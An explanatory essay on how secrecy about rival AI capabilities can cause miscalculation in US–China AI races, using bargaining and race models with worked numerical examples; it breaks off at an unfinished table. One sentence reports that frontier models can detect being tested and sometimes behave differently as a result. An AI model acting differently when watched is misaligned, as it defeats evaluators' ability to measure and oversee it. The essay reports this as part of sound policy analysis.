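# Secrecy about rivals' AI capabilities and the risk of miscalculation in AI races

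## What rivals in an AI race can and cannot know about each other

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build more capable AI before their rivals do. They keep much of their work secret, so each has private information, meaning facts about itself that its rivals do not know, such as the strength of a model it has trained but not released. A capability estimate is an outsider's judgement of what a rival's AI can do, or how many months ahead or behind the rival is. Governments and companies use these estimates to decide how fast to build, how long to spend on safety testing, what to demand in negotiations and, at the extreme, whether to attack. Miscalculation means a harmful decision based on a wrong estimate of a rival's capability or intentions.

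### The rivals and the prize

Companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete to produce them in the United States, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Moonshot. Most American frontier models are closed, with their designs secret, while Chinese firms seek wide adoption of cheaper open models, as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Anyone can download an open model and study it on their own machines, but a Chinese analyst studying a closed American model sees only its answers, and must first get round the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic place on access from China.

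The US and Chinese governments stand behind the companies, and China's aims are harder to read. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall and colleagues think that Beijing does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the AGI level. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND analyst Karl Mueller allows that Chinese leaders might prefer to be "fast followers", letting the Americans get there first and then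 putting the technology to better use. Anyone who speaks of a two-sided race is therefore relying on an estimate of Chinese intentions that may be wrong.

The idea that the race has one winner raises the stakes. AI systems already help write the software behind their successors. If that help grows strong enough, each generation could speed up the next in a self-reinforcing cycle called an intelligence explosion. A lead of a few months might then widen into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist the side that holds it. Mueller lists what enthusiasts expect such a lead to bring: unstoppable offensive weapons, a shield against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's politics.

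James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume, doubts much of this. A state with nuclear weapons can use decoys, keep its command systems off the network and move its launchers about, and an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. He thinks the side that reaches AGI second would still be safe from conquest. But even if he is right, his argument can reduce the danger only if leaders believe it. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers expect from the technology than on what it can do or how fast it is coming.

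Races for a new technology such as AI differ from older arms races, in which states build more of the same weapon. A government that misjudges the size of a rival's tank force by a tenth is only slightly wrong about the rival's strength. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that the reward for a new technology may arrive all at once, so a small error about who is ahead can reverse what a government expects of its future. They add that racing to win takes effort away from safety, and that an accident with a powerful technology could harm every state, including the winner.

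### What shows from outside

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set during a training run. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, describes two stages of training in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues. In the first, the network processes large swaths of the internet and tries to predict each next piece of text. Each error shifts the weights slightly, until the network has learned language and a good deal about the world. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error. It attempts problems, each attempt is scored, and the weights move towards whatever scored well. Developers keep making the problems harder. Training uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the result is a file that its owner can copy and store almost anywhere.

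Outsiders can observe some parts of AI development but not others because the inputs are bulky and the product is not.

| Part of AI development | What an outsider can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, export records, company accounts | Smuggled chips; which project uses which chips |
| Data centres and electricity | Buildings, cooling plant and grid connections, often from satellite images | Whether the machines are training a new model or serving customers |
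| Released models | Answers to test questions; for open models, the weights as well | The training methods and data; abilities that nobody has yet drawn out |
| Algorithms | Occasional research papers | Most recent gains in efficiency |
| Internal models | Leaks and the developer's own statements | How strong they are, and sometimes that they exist |
| AI's contribution to the developer's research | The developer's own claims | How much faster the research now goes |

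Developers use and test internal models that they have not released, so every public comparison is out of date by an unknown amount. A rival's strength also depends on its algorithms, which multiply the value of its hardware. Suppose an analyst can estimate a rival's compute (the computing power it uses to train or run models) to within 20 per cent either way, but knows the efficiency of its algorithms only to within a factor of three either way. The strength of the finished model depends roughly on the product of the two, and the analyst's highest estimate of that product would be more than thirteen times the lowest. Even if the analyst knew the compute exactly, the highest estimate would still be nine times the lowest.

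Rivals' AI progress is harder to observe than their nuclear forces. Missiles and launchers are physical objects that satellites could eventually count, although American officials in the late 1950s overestimated the Soviet total and perceived a "missile gap" that did not exist. The political scientist Sarah Kreps writes in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that AI developers' real progress, by contrast, lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. A model's civilian and military uses also look alike, so an observer who learned exactly what a rival had built would still have to guess its purpose.

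The last row of the table is the hardest to estimate and probably the most important, because it determines how fast AI will progress. In The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI to develop better AI, while Chinese firms with limited compute think humans are a long way from losing control of that process. If Chan is right, a Chinese official who reasons from conditions at home may underestimate how fast American laboratories are moving, and an American official who does the same could overestimate the speed of Chinese ones.

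*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that an acceleration in AI progress over months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A sudden jump, perhaps from a large algorithmic discovery, might catch China off guard, though IAPS thinks such a jump would be surprising given how steady progress has been. But the record of steady progress comes mostly from models that developers chose to release, so a sudden jump inside a laboratory would not show up in it until later.

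### Concealment, poor measurement and biased reading

Estimates of a rival go wrong for three separate reasons, and the remedies differ.

Concealment is the most obvious limit on what rivals can know about each other. A developer or state may withhold what it knows or release only a selected part of it. Commercial secrecy and fear account for much of this. Mueller counts concealment and deception among the ways to protect AI facilities from attack, since an attacker cannot aim well at what it cannot find. But the same secrecy leaves the rival to guess what the facilities contain. A weak side may also bluff, using a claim or display to make a rival overestimate its strength. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, told Fox News that no one could check whether China was keeping to a promise about AI. He compared the situation unfavourably with the Cold War, and the Associated Press quoted him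 as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

Even if everyone were honest, rivals could still misjudge each other's AI capabilities because a developer may not know what its own model can do. Results on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, depend on how testers phrase the questions and what tools they give the model, and users sometimes find abilities that the tests missed. Rendall and colleagues call AI a technology that "escapes easy counting" and describe present assessments of it as imprecise and frequently off target. They also note that frontier models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. A government that received a rival's complete test records would also receive its measurement errors. Emery-Xu and colleagues include in their model a case in which neither side knows even its own capability. They regard this as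 a lower bound on knowledge, since real states have at least some idea of how to build their systems. Actual developers know more than that but less than everything about their own capabilities, and nobody has shown exactly how much they know.

People can misread a rival through bias even when they have good data. In their review of earlier work on war, Emery-Xu and colleagues mention two long-suspected biases. States tend to be too optimistic about their own chances of winning and too pessimistic about the intentions behind a rival's build-up. The combination is bad because a leader with both biases expects a fight and expects to win it.

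Something like the second bias appeared in September 2026, when leading American developers called for slower development and tighter safety rules. According to The Week, Chinese leaders saw these calls as an attempt to hold their country back and secure an American monopoly. In Washington, Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". Both sides were responding to the same public statements, and each thought they helped the other. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, went further and cited experts who said that American anxiety about China's progress was distorting Washington's priorities. That may well be true, but the newspaper has an interest in saying so, and its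 article is better evidence of mutual suspicion than of American error.

More disclosure directly reduces only the errors that come from concealment. Better tests are the remedy for poor measurement. Bias may survive both.

### Overestimates and underestimates

The usual worry about overestimating a rival's capabilities is that a side will race needlessly, cutting safety work to go faster because it believes the rival is close behind or already ahead. It might even attack a programme that posed no threat. A side that underestimates its rival may become complacent, leaving its security weak and failing to prepare for the rival's success. It may also make a reckless demand because it thinks the rival is too weak to refuse. Rendall and colleagues describe a version of this second error in which one state has secretly penetrated the other's computer systems. The victim enters a confrontation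 without knowing that its forces are already compromised, and both sides go to war expecting to win.

These pairings are tendencies, and they can reverse depending on which side makes the error. Suppose two developers are twelve months apart. If the leader overestimates the follower and believes the gap is three months, it hurries. If the follower underestimates the leader and believes the same, it also hurries, even though it is too far behind to win. A follower that overestimates the leader and thinks it is three years behind might slow down or drop out, which Emery-Xu and colleagues note would lower the risk of an accident. It might also decide that it cannot compete and look for another way to stop the leader. The effect of an error therefore depends on its direction, who made it, and how close it makes the race appear.

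### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later; the standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes a rival is about to strike; the standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Writers on AI often say "preemptive" when they mean preventive, but the distinction is useful because the two kinds of attack rest on different estimates.

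A state considering a preemptive attack must judge what its rival will do in the next hours or days, and it can look for physical signs such as troops leaving barracks. For a preventive attack, it must instead estimate how advanced the rival's AI is now, how fast it will improve, what power it will confer and how the rival will use that power. Most of the evidence for this forecast is in the hidden part of AI development.

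Mueller considers prevention the path to conflict most relevant to a race for AGI, and he defines it broadly, to include cyberattacks and sabotage as well as missiles. The targets might be data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves or the people who build them. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think preventive war over AI is unlikely in absolute terms, and more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly than as a way to stop a rival from gaining one. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for doubt, including the nuclear weapons on both sides, but they expect the temptation to be greatest if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. Yet that is the development outsiders are least able to see. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that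 this difficulty makes war less likely, because intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify one, and no obvious threshold exists at which a state would have to act. That reasoning holds for a cautious government, but a frightened one might act on poor intelligence.

### The evidence

Kreps argues that "uncertainty rather than capability drives miscalculation", and that a quick advance that rivals can observe would be safer than a slow one they cannot. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more information can reduce the danger but can also increase it, because two sides may learn that they are level and race harder. No single kind of evidence can decide between these views.

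Formal models of bargaining can show how private information prevents an agreement that would have suited both sides, and models of races can show when knowing a rival's position leads to more caution or less. Neither kind of model shows how often such conditions hold. Evidence of that has to come from what governments did in earlier weapons races, where archives now reveal both the estimates and the truth, though weapons were easier to count than algorithms are. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI offer a more direct test, since analysts can compare forecasts with the models that later appeared. Reports of espionage help show how much secrecy really hides, but many come from governments and companies that are arguing for a position. War games put people in the position of leaders with bad information, but the players face no real risk. Strategists' arguments about attack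 remain untested because no state has openly gone to war over a rival's AI. The first transparency measures can at least show what developers and governments are willing to reveal.

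## Bargaining models: how hidden strength leads to bluffing, failed deals and mistaken attacks

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee its outcome would do better to agree to that outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) tries to explain why governments sometimes fail to do so. The article doesn't discuss AI, and Fearon's sceptical chapter on AGI came three decades later. But private information, one of the two main causes of war he identified, is plentiful in an AI race.

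He accepts that leaders are often irrational, and that some start wars whose costs fall on soldiers and citizens. He sets both points aside and asks how leaders who do weigh the costs could still end up fighting.

### Why a deal better than war exists

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize, which Fearon scales to a size of 1. The prize might be territory or, in a dispute over AI, the terms of a treaty, such as how much compute each side may use. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize. Fighting also inflicts losses of a on A and b on B, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

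A prefers a settlement that gives it the share x, and leaves 1 − x for B, to war if x is above p − a. B prefers the same settlement to war if x is below p + b. Each side would lose something in a war, so a and b are both above zero, and there is always a range of shares between p − a and p + b that both sides prefer to fighting. This is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

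Fearon also gives the argument in dollars. Two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each ($50 on average, less the $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both.

The result depends on three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. The sides must be able to divide the prize finely, or make up the difference with money or concessions on something else.

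Two sides that disagree about the odds can miss a deal that both would prefer to fighting. If each person in the $100 example feels sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. The economist John Harsanyi argued, however, that two rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same estimate. If so, rational leaders can disagree about the odds only if they have private information, and they could agree on the odds and find the deal by sharing it. Fearon argues that war can occur because each side wants good terms as well as peace, which gives it a reason to mislead the other instead of sharing what it knows.

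### A gamble that leads to war

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how this works. B's chance of winning a war is either 0.2 or 0.6. B knows which, perhaps because it has tested an internal model that makes its cyber forces much stronger than they look. A knows only that the two are equally likely. War costs each side 0.1 of the prize. A makes a single offer, which B accepts if it is at least as good as fighting.

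A weak B expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war, and a strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The only offers that make sense for A are 0.5, which satisfies B whatever its strength, and 0.1, which satisfies B only if it is weak. Anything in between would give a weak B more than it needs and still fail to satisfy a strong one.

| A's offer to B | A's result if B is weak | A's result if B is strong | A's average result | Chance of war |
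|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3, after a war | 0.6 | One half |

If A cares only about its average result, it offers 0.1 and accepts an even chance of war, having judged the odds correctly. War destroys 0.2 of the prize, although a deal that both sides would have preferred was available. Had A known B's strength, it would have offered 0.5 to a strong B and 0.1 to a weak one, keeping 0.7 of the prize on average and avoiding war.

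Either of two changes to the numbers makes A more careful. The first is a higher cost of war. If war costs each side 0.25 instead of 0.1, a strong B will settle for 0.35, so the safe offer leaves A with 0.65, while the gamble averages only 0.575. The second is less uncertainty about B's strength. If war costs are still 0.1 but B's chance of winning is either 0.35 or 0.45, which has the same average as before, the safe offer gives A 0.65 and the gamble averages 0.6. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier theorists for general versions of both results. War is ruled out only if its joint cost is large enough, and a wider spread of possible strengths makes war more likely.

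In a contest between the United States and China, nuclear weapons make war extremely costly, which favours the safe offer. But hidden algorithms and internal models widen the range of strengths a rival might have, which favours a riskier offer.

### Why a claim of strength carries no information

Asking B how strong it is would not help A. If A believed the answer, a weak B would get 0.5 instead of 0.1 by claiming to be strong, so it would make that claim. A strong B would truthfully say the same thing, so A would still put the chance that B is strong at one half. Fearon proves more generally that if making an announcement does not itself reduce B's payoff, A makes the same demand whatever B says, unless A chooses its demands at random.

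His historical case is the July 1914 crisis. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told Germany's ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they expected Russia to talk this way whether or not it would fight. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, meanwhile, hid the strength of German support for Austria, since revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor. Britain's foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time backing down had become harder for both Germany and Austria.

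A bluff can work without fully convincing A. In the worked example, A gambles if it puts the chance that B is weak above one in three, so a weak B needs to raise A's estimate that it is strong from one half to just over two thirds. A leaked test result or a well-staged demonstration might be enough. If the bluff works, A makes the generous offer and there is no war. The danger is that A learns to expect bluffs and ignores a B that really is strong.

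A side may also want to look weaker than it is. Fearon notes, among other reasons, that revealing strength can expose forces to attack or spoil a planned first strike. The same AI developer may exaggerate its progress to attract investors or deter a rival, and play it down if it fears sabotage, theft or regulation. Outsiders who hear nothing about a developer's internal models cannot tell whether it has nothing to report or is hiding something.

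### Costly signals, and what a demonstration gives away

B's words don't reveal its type because both types can say the same thing at no cost. A costly signal conveys information because a side of the other type would be unwilling to imitate it. Fearon lists the common ones: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making public promises that would hurt a leader at home if they proved false. Public promises are a form of tying hands, which Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe as raising the future cost of breaking a commitment. They discuss how a state could signal restraint, but the same method can signal a willingness to fight.

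The test is hard to meet in the worked example. Suppose that once A knows B's type, the two sides split equally the 0.2 they save by avoiding war. A strong B then gets 0.6 and a weak B gets 0.2. A weak B would gain 0.4 by passing for strong, while a strong B would gain only 0.1 over fighting if A recognised it. The signal must therefore lower a weak B's payoff by more than 0.4 and a strong B's by less than 0.1. Spending a lot of money fails this test because it lowers both types' payoffs equally.

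Acts that raise the risk of war can be credible signals of strength, because a strong side has less to fear from war. Fearon concludes that a rational state may deliberately run a real risk of war to show that it will fight, so costly signals may increase the overall danger. In an extreme case, a rising state might start a conflict to prove that it is stronger than others realise.

A demonstration can destroy the capability it proves, although it otherwise looks like a better signal, since a side that lacks the capability cannot demonstrate it. Suppose that a strong B's 0.6 chance of winning a war depends on an AI system that has found a way into A's military networks. If B shows this to A, A repairs the flaw, and B's chance falls to 0.3. With an equal split of the savings, B would then get 0.3 in a deal, whereas it could expect 0.5 by keeping the method secret and going to war. A strong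 B that reasons this way stays silent, so A still believes that B is equally likely to be weak or strong.

Fearon finds this pattern in the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, while Japan's chief of staff put its chance of winning at one half if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and it knew the quality of its own reformed army better than any European power except Britain did. Japan was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar and his advisers were confident in their strength and conceded nothing of substance. Japan could not correct them, because they had no reason to believe its claims of strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

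Lindsey (2015) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that this difficulty is exaggerated, because soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their strength credibly without losing much. Some AI abilities seem easy to show. A state could ask its rival to choose an unsolved mathematical problem, then send back a proof that the rival could check without seeing the model. But the rival would not know how much human help or compute went into the proof, and skill in mathematics is only loosely related to the outcome of a war. Abilities that bear more directly on war, such as finding unknown flaws in software, lose value when a rival learns of them. Giving a rival free use of a model has a different drawback, because the rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation.

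### Arming in secret

The example treated B's strength as a given, but states choose how much to build and how much of it to show. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) in which states that others see as relatively weak tend to arm in private, because this gets them better terms. Similarly, if an AI developer that everyone believes is a year behind builds quietly, its rivals will go on planning for a weaker opponent.

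Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, start with two states that have no private information. The states invest in their forces and then bargain, and the payoffs of a war depend on those investments. In a large class of such models, states have an incentive to create uncertainty about their exact strength, even though this leads to a risk of war.

Suppose that B in the worked example begins with a 0.2 chance of winning a war and can raise it to 0.6 by secretly spending 0.2 of the prize. If A were sure that B had armed, it would offer 0.5, and B would do better to take that offer unarmed. If A were sure that B had not armed, it would offer 0.1, and B would do better to arm and fight, ending with 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Neither belief can last, so the only stable pattern is a mixture in which B arms two times in three and A makes the generous offer half the time.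 At those frequencies, A expects the same return from either offer, and B expects the same return whether or not it arms. War breaks out whenever an armed B gets the low offer, which happens one time in three.

Neither an armed nor an unarmed B gains by letting inspectors in. An unarmed B would lose its chance of a generous offer, and an armed B gets 0.5 before costs whether A concedes or fights. If A could see B's forces regardless of B's wishes, B would always arm, A would always offer 0.5, and there would be no wars. In this example, openness would therefore bring peace but also more arming, which is a good trade only if the weapons are safe to build in a hurry.

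### Attacking a programme that may not exist

In that example, A cannot strike while B is still building. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider what happens when it can. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If the decision to invest is perfectly transparent, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the investment. If the investment can escape detection, a state may be tempted to build in secret and finish before its rival can stop it. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons before the 2003 war, though the political scientist William Spaniel argues that imperfect information cannot explain that war.

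A second example shows how often such an attack might hit nothing. Suppose that A sees a 15 per cent chance that B has a secret AI programme close to a dangerous lead. A warning sign, say a sudden jump in the electricity use of a remote data centre, appears in 80 per cent of the cases in which there is a programme and in 20 per cent of the cases in which there is not. A attacks if it puts the chance of a programme above 20 per cent. That threshold suits a government which believes that an attack would certainly stop the programme, and that letting the programme succeed would be five times as bad as the attack itself. Out of 1,000 such situations:

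| | B has a secret programme | B has no programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign appears | 120 | 170 | 290 |
| No warning sign | 30 | 680 | 710 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The sign raises A's estimate from 15 per cent to 120 out of 290, or 41 per cent. That is well above the threshold, so A attacks. In 170 of the 290 attacks, or 59 per cent, the target has no programme. Another 30 real programmes show no sign and continue undisturbed. Most of A's attacks are mistaken even though it has applied the rules of probability correctly, because states without programmes are much more common and even a modest rate of false alarms among them produces many targets.

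Concealment by states that have programmes harms states that do not. If secret programmes become better hidden, so that the sign appears in only 40 per cent of them, it appears in 60 cases with a programme and 170 without. After seeing the sign, A now puts the chance that B has a programme at 26 per cent, which is still above its threshold for attacking. It attacks as before, and in 74 per cent of its attacks B has no programme. B cannot avert an attack by denying that it has a programme, because it would also deny having one if it did.

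A more accurate warning system reduces mistaken attacks. If the false-alarm rate falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, A attacks about 43 innocent targets per 1,000 situations instead of 170. But poor intelligence can be more dangerous than none when A starts out trusting. Without any warning system, A would stay at its initial estimate of 15 per cent, below the threshold, and would never attack. If A starts out more suspicious, even the original system reduces mistaken attacks. At an initial estimate of 25 per cent, A attacks every time without intelligence, and 750 of its 1,000 attacks are mistaken. With the original system, it attacks 350 times, and 150 of those attacks are mistaken.

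The threshold for attacking matters just as much. A government that thought a rival's success would be 25 times as bad as an attack would attack if it put the probability of a hidden programme above 4 per cent. It would do so even without a warning sign, since 30 of the 710 cases without one, or 4.2 per cent, involve a hidden programme. If it thought success would be only twice as bad, its threshold would be 50 per cent, and it would not attack even after seeing the sign. A rival's nuclear weapons raise the threshold, and a belief that success would bring a decisive strategic advantage lowers it.

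None of these percentages comes from measurements of AI, but the rate of false alarms would probably be high because commercial data centres grow too.

### Waiting until the rival is close

In the second example, A made only one decision, but in practice a government can watch a programme for years. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that may build nuclear weapons and a rival that imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. If the two sides have no deal, the observer waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. The programme advances at random times, and the observer finds out at random times, which leads to surprise weapons, crises over suspected progress and some "mistaken" preventive wars. Bas and Coe report that a programme's progress and the intelligence estimates of it explain the character and outcome of most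 real confrontations between a state building the bomb and a potential attacker. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme does.

Misjudging a rival's progress by months can be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose that A will attack when it thinks a rival is six months from finishing, and that its estimates can be wrong by a year either way. If the rival is six months away but A estimates eighteen, A waits and the rival finishes first. If the rival is eighteen months away but A estimates six, A attacks a year earlier than its policy required, when there was still time to negotiate and the programme might still have failed.

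Bas and Coe find that better monitoring, or measures that delay a programme, may encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that a rival that trusts its monitoring can hold back from attacking early, which makes it safer to start a programme. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a Chicago Policy Review article about their work, lists sabotage and missile defence among other measures that may have unintended effects, and reports their advice to judge each policy by its effect on each potential builder.

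In another paper, Bas and Coe conclude that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal must be more generous, and it rests on the threat of immediate conflict. A state that expects a generous late deal will refuse an early one. If the same logic applied to AI, a state could get better terms by appearing to be months away from a breakthrough, so it would have a reason to bluff about its timetable, although the bluff could also provoke an attack.

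The analogy with nuclear programmes is seriously limited, because a nuclear programme ends in a weapon that either exists or does not. In the online appendix to their 2016 paper, Bas and Coe prove that once the builder has nuclear weapons, its rival offers an acceptable deal and no war occurs, which confines the danger to the years before completion. AI development has no agreed point of completion. Two governments could have the same estimate of a rival's present models and still disagree about how close it is to becoming dangerous, because they disagree about what it would have to build first.

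### How well the models fit AI

Leaders are not as rational as these models require. Fearon discusses the possibility that rivals disagree about the odds because the world is complicated and analysts with the same facts can reach different conclusions. He calls this explanation plausible but leaves it out because it involves limits on reasoning rather than private information. For AI, it may be the more important explanation. Experts who read the same public evidence already disagree about whether a lead of a few months would matter in a war, and two governments that exchanged all their secrets could still disagree.

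Schub adds in *Are You Certain?* that leaders often exaggerate how precise their information is, especially if they have no combat experience or exclude the officials responsible for diplomacy from the estimate. He argues that certainty promotes peace when the evidence justifies it but can make war more likely when it doesn't.

The first worked example supports his point. With war costs of 0.25, a careful A makes the safe offer and there is no war. If A instead treats B's average chance of winning, 0.4, as exact, it offers 0.15 and expects B to accept. But a strong B can get 0.35 by fighting, so it goes to war. A would be surprised by war half the time. An analyst who reported only a best guess of a rival's AI strength, without the range around it, would put a government in the same position.

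Even if leaders are rational, the models do not predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term*, which builds on Fearon's article, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether uncertainty leads to fighting in a given case is partly random. The models can identify what raises the risk of war over AI, but not the probability that a given year's secrecy will cause one.

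The numbers 0.2 and 0.6 are also hard to justify, because nobody knows how to convert an AI lead into a chance of victory. Patell and Guest share Fearon's later doubts about a decisive advantage and regard the most dramatic military uses of AI as speculative. B may not know its own chance either. If both sides were equally ignorant and knew it, they would share an estimate and could settle on that basis. But the private-information argument still applies when one side thinks it knows more than the other, and a developer with an untested internal model may well think so.

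Emery-Xu and colleagues object that the prize in a technology race may not be divisible, since the reward may come all at once. Fearon's usual answer is that states can pay each other, link one issue to another or even draw lots. In principle, the winner of an AI race could share the profits or give its rival access to the technology, but the rival would have difficulty making sure that the winner kept its promise.

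That difficulty falls under Fearon's other main cause of war, the inability to commit to a deal, as does preventive war. He argues that two states that understood each other's strength and motives perfectly could still fight if one expected the other to grow stronger and break its promises. Debs and Monteiro are more hopeful about transparency because they treat growth in power as mostly a state's own decision, which a visible threat can deter. AI fits their account only in part, because firms build most frontier models for paying customers, and a government that threatened war over every large investment by a rival's firms would struggle to be believed.

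## Race models: does knowing a rival's position make a race safer?

Bargaining models explain wars that governments choose, but an AI race could also end in a disastrous accident if a developer in a hurry skipped tests and released a powerful system it could not control. Researchers use race models to study how much safety a competitor will give up to finish first, and whether it gives up more or less once it knows how strong its rival is.

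In the early and much-discussed *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that a race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised their model and reached the more mixed answer.

### A race that the best performer always wins

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest performance wins. Its AI works with probability equal to its safety level, s, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

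A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters relative to recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its performance, which seldom changes the winner if capabilities range up to 10. If all capabilities are close to zero, recklessness decides the race and nobody takes precautions.

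Armstrong and colleagues find a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own, for each of three information conditions. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows all of them. The differences are easiest to see with two rivals, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

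With no information, both rivals take full precautions. Each then wins half the time and its AI always works, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about 0.005, because that is how often its capability falls short of the rival's by less than 0.01. But its AI now fails in 1 per cent of the races it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by about the same amount. Larger cuts lose more than they gain, so neither rival cuts safety, and the risk of disaster is 0.

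When each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety level at half that capability. Suppose a team has capability x and safety level s, and its rival follows this rule. The rival's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so its performance, which is also half its capability, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The team's performance is x − s, so it wins with probability x − s. Its expected payoff is its chance of winning times the chance that its AI works, or s(x − s). This is largest at s = x/2, so the rule is the best response to a rival who follows it. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 4/3. The winner's safety level therefore averages 2/3, and the risk is 1/3.

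With public information, only the gap between the rivals matters. The follower can overtake only by setting its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap. If the leader's safety level is no greater than the gap, the follower cannot overtake even with no precautions. The leader therefore sets its safety level equal to the gap, or takes full precautions if the gap is 1 or more. For a gap g below 1, the risk is 1 − g. Small gaps are more common than large ones (the probability density of a gap g is 1 − g/2), so the average risk is the integral of (1 − g)(1 − g/2) from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 3/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

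Close races account for most of this. The gap is below 0.5 in 44 per cent of races, and those races produce 80 per cent of the risk. Three pairs of rivals show how the two conditions differ:

| Capabilities of the two rivals | Risk of disaster, private information | Risk of disaster, public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
| 1.3 and 0.2 | 35% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 80% | 90% |

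Teams are reckless when they are weak if information is private, and when they are closely matched if it is public. The stronger team always wins, so under private information the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as the range of capabilities widens. Under public information, two strong teams can still be reckless if they are closely matched. If capabilities range up to 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent with private information and 9.7 per cent with public information.

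### Enmity and the number of rivals

Lower enmity makes the leader safer, because the follower has less reason to overtake. Suppose the leader has a safety level of s and a capability lead of g, and enmity is e. A follower that accepts defeat expects a payoff of (1 − e)s. To overtake, it must cut its own safety level to just below s − g, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − g. It therefore accepts defeat as long as s is no greater than g/e. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can be twice as safe as at an enmity of 1 with the same lead, up to the limit of full precautions.

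Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following risks for a few different races:

| Rivals | Enmity | Highest possible capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
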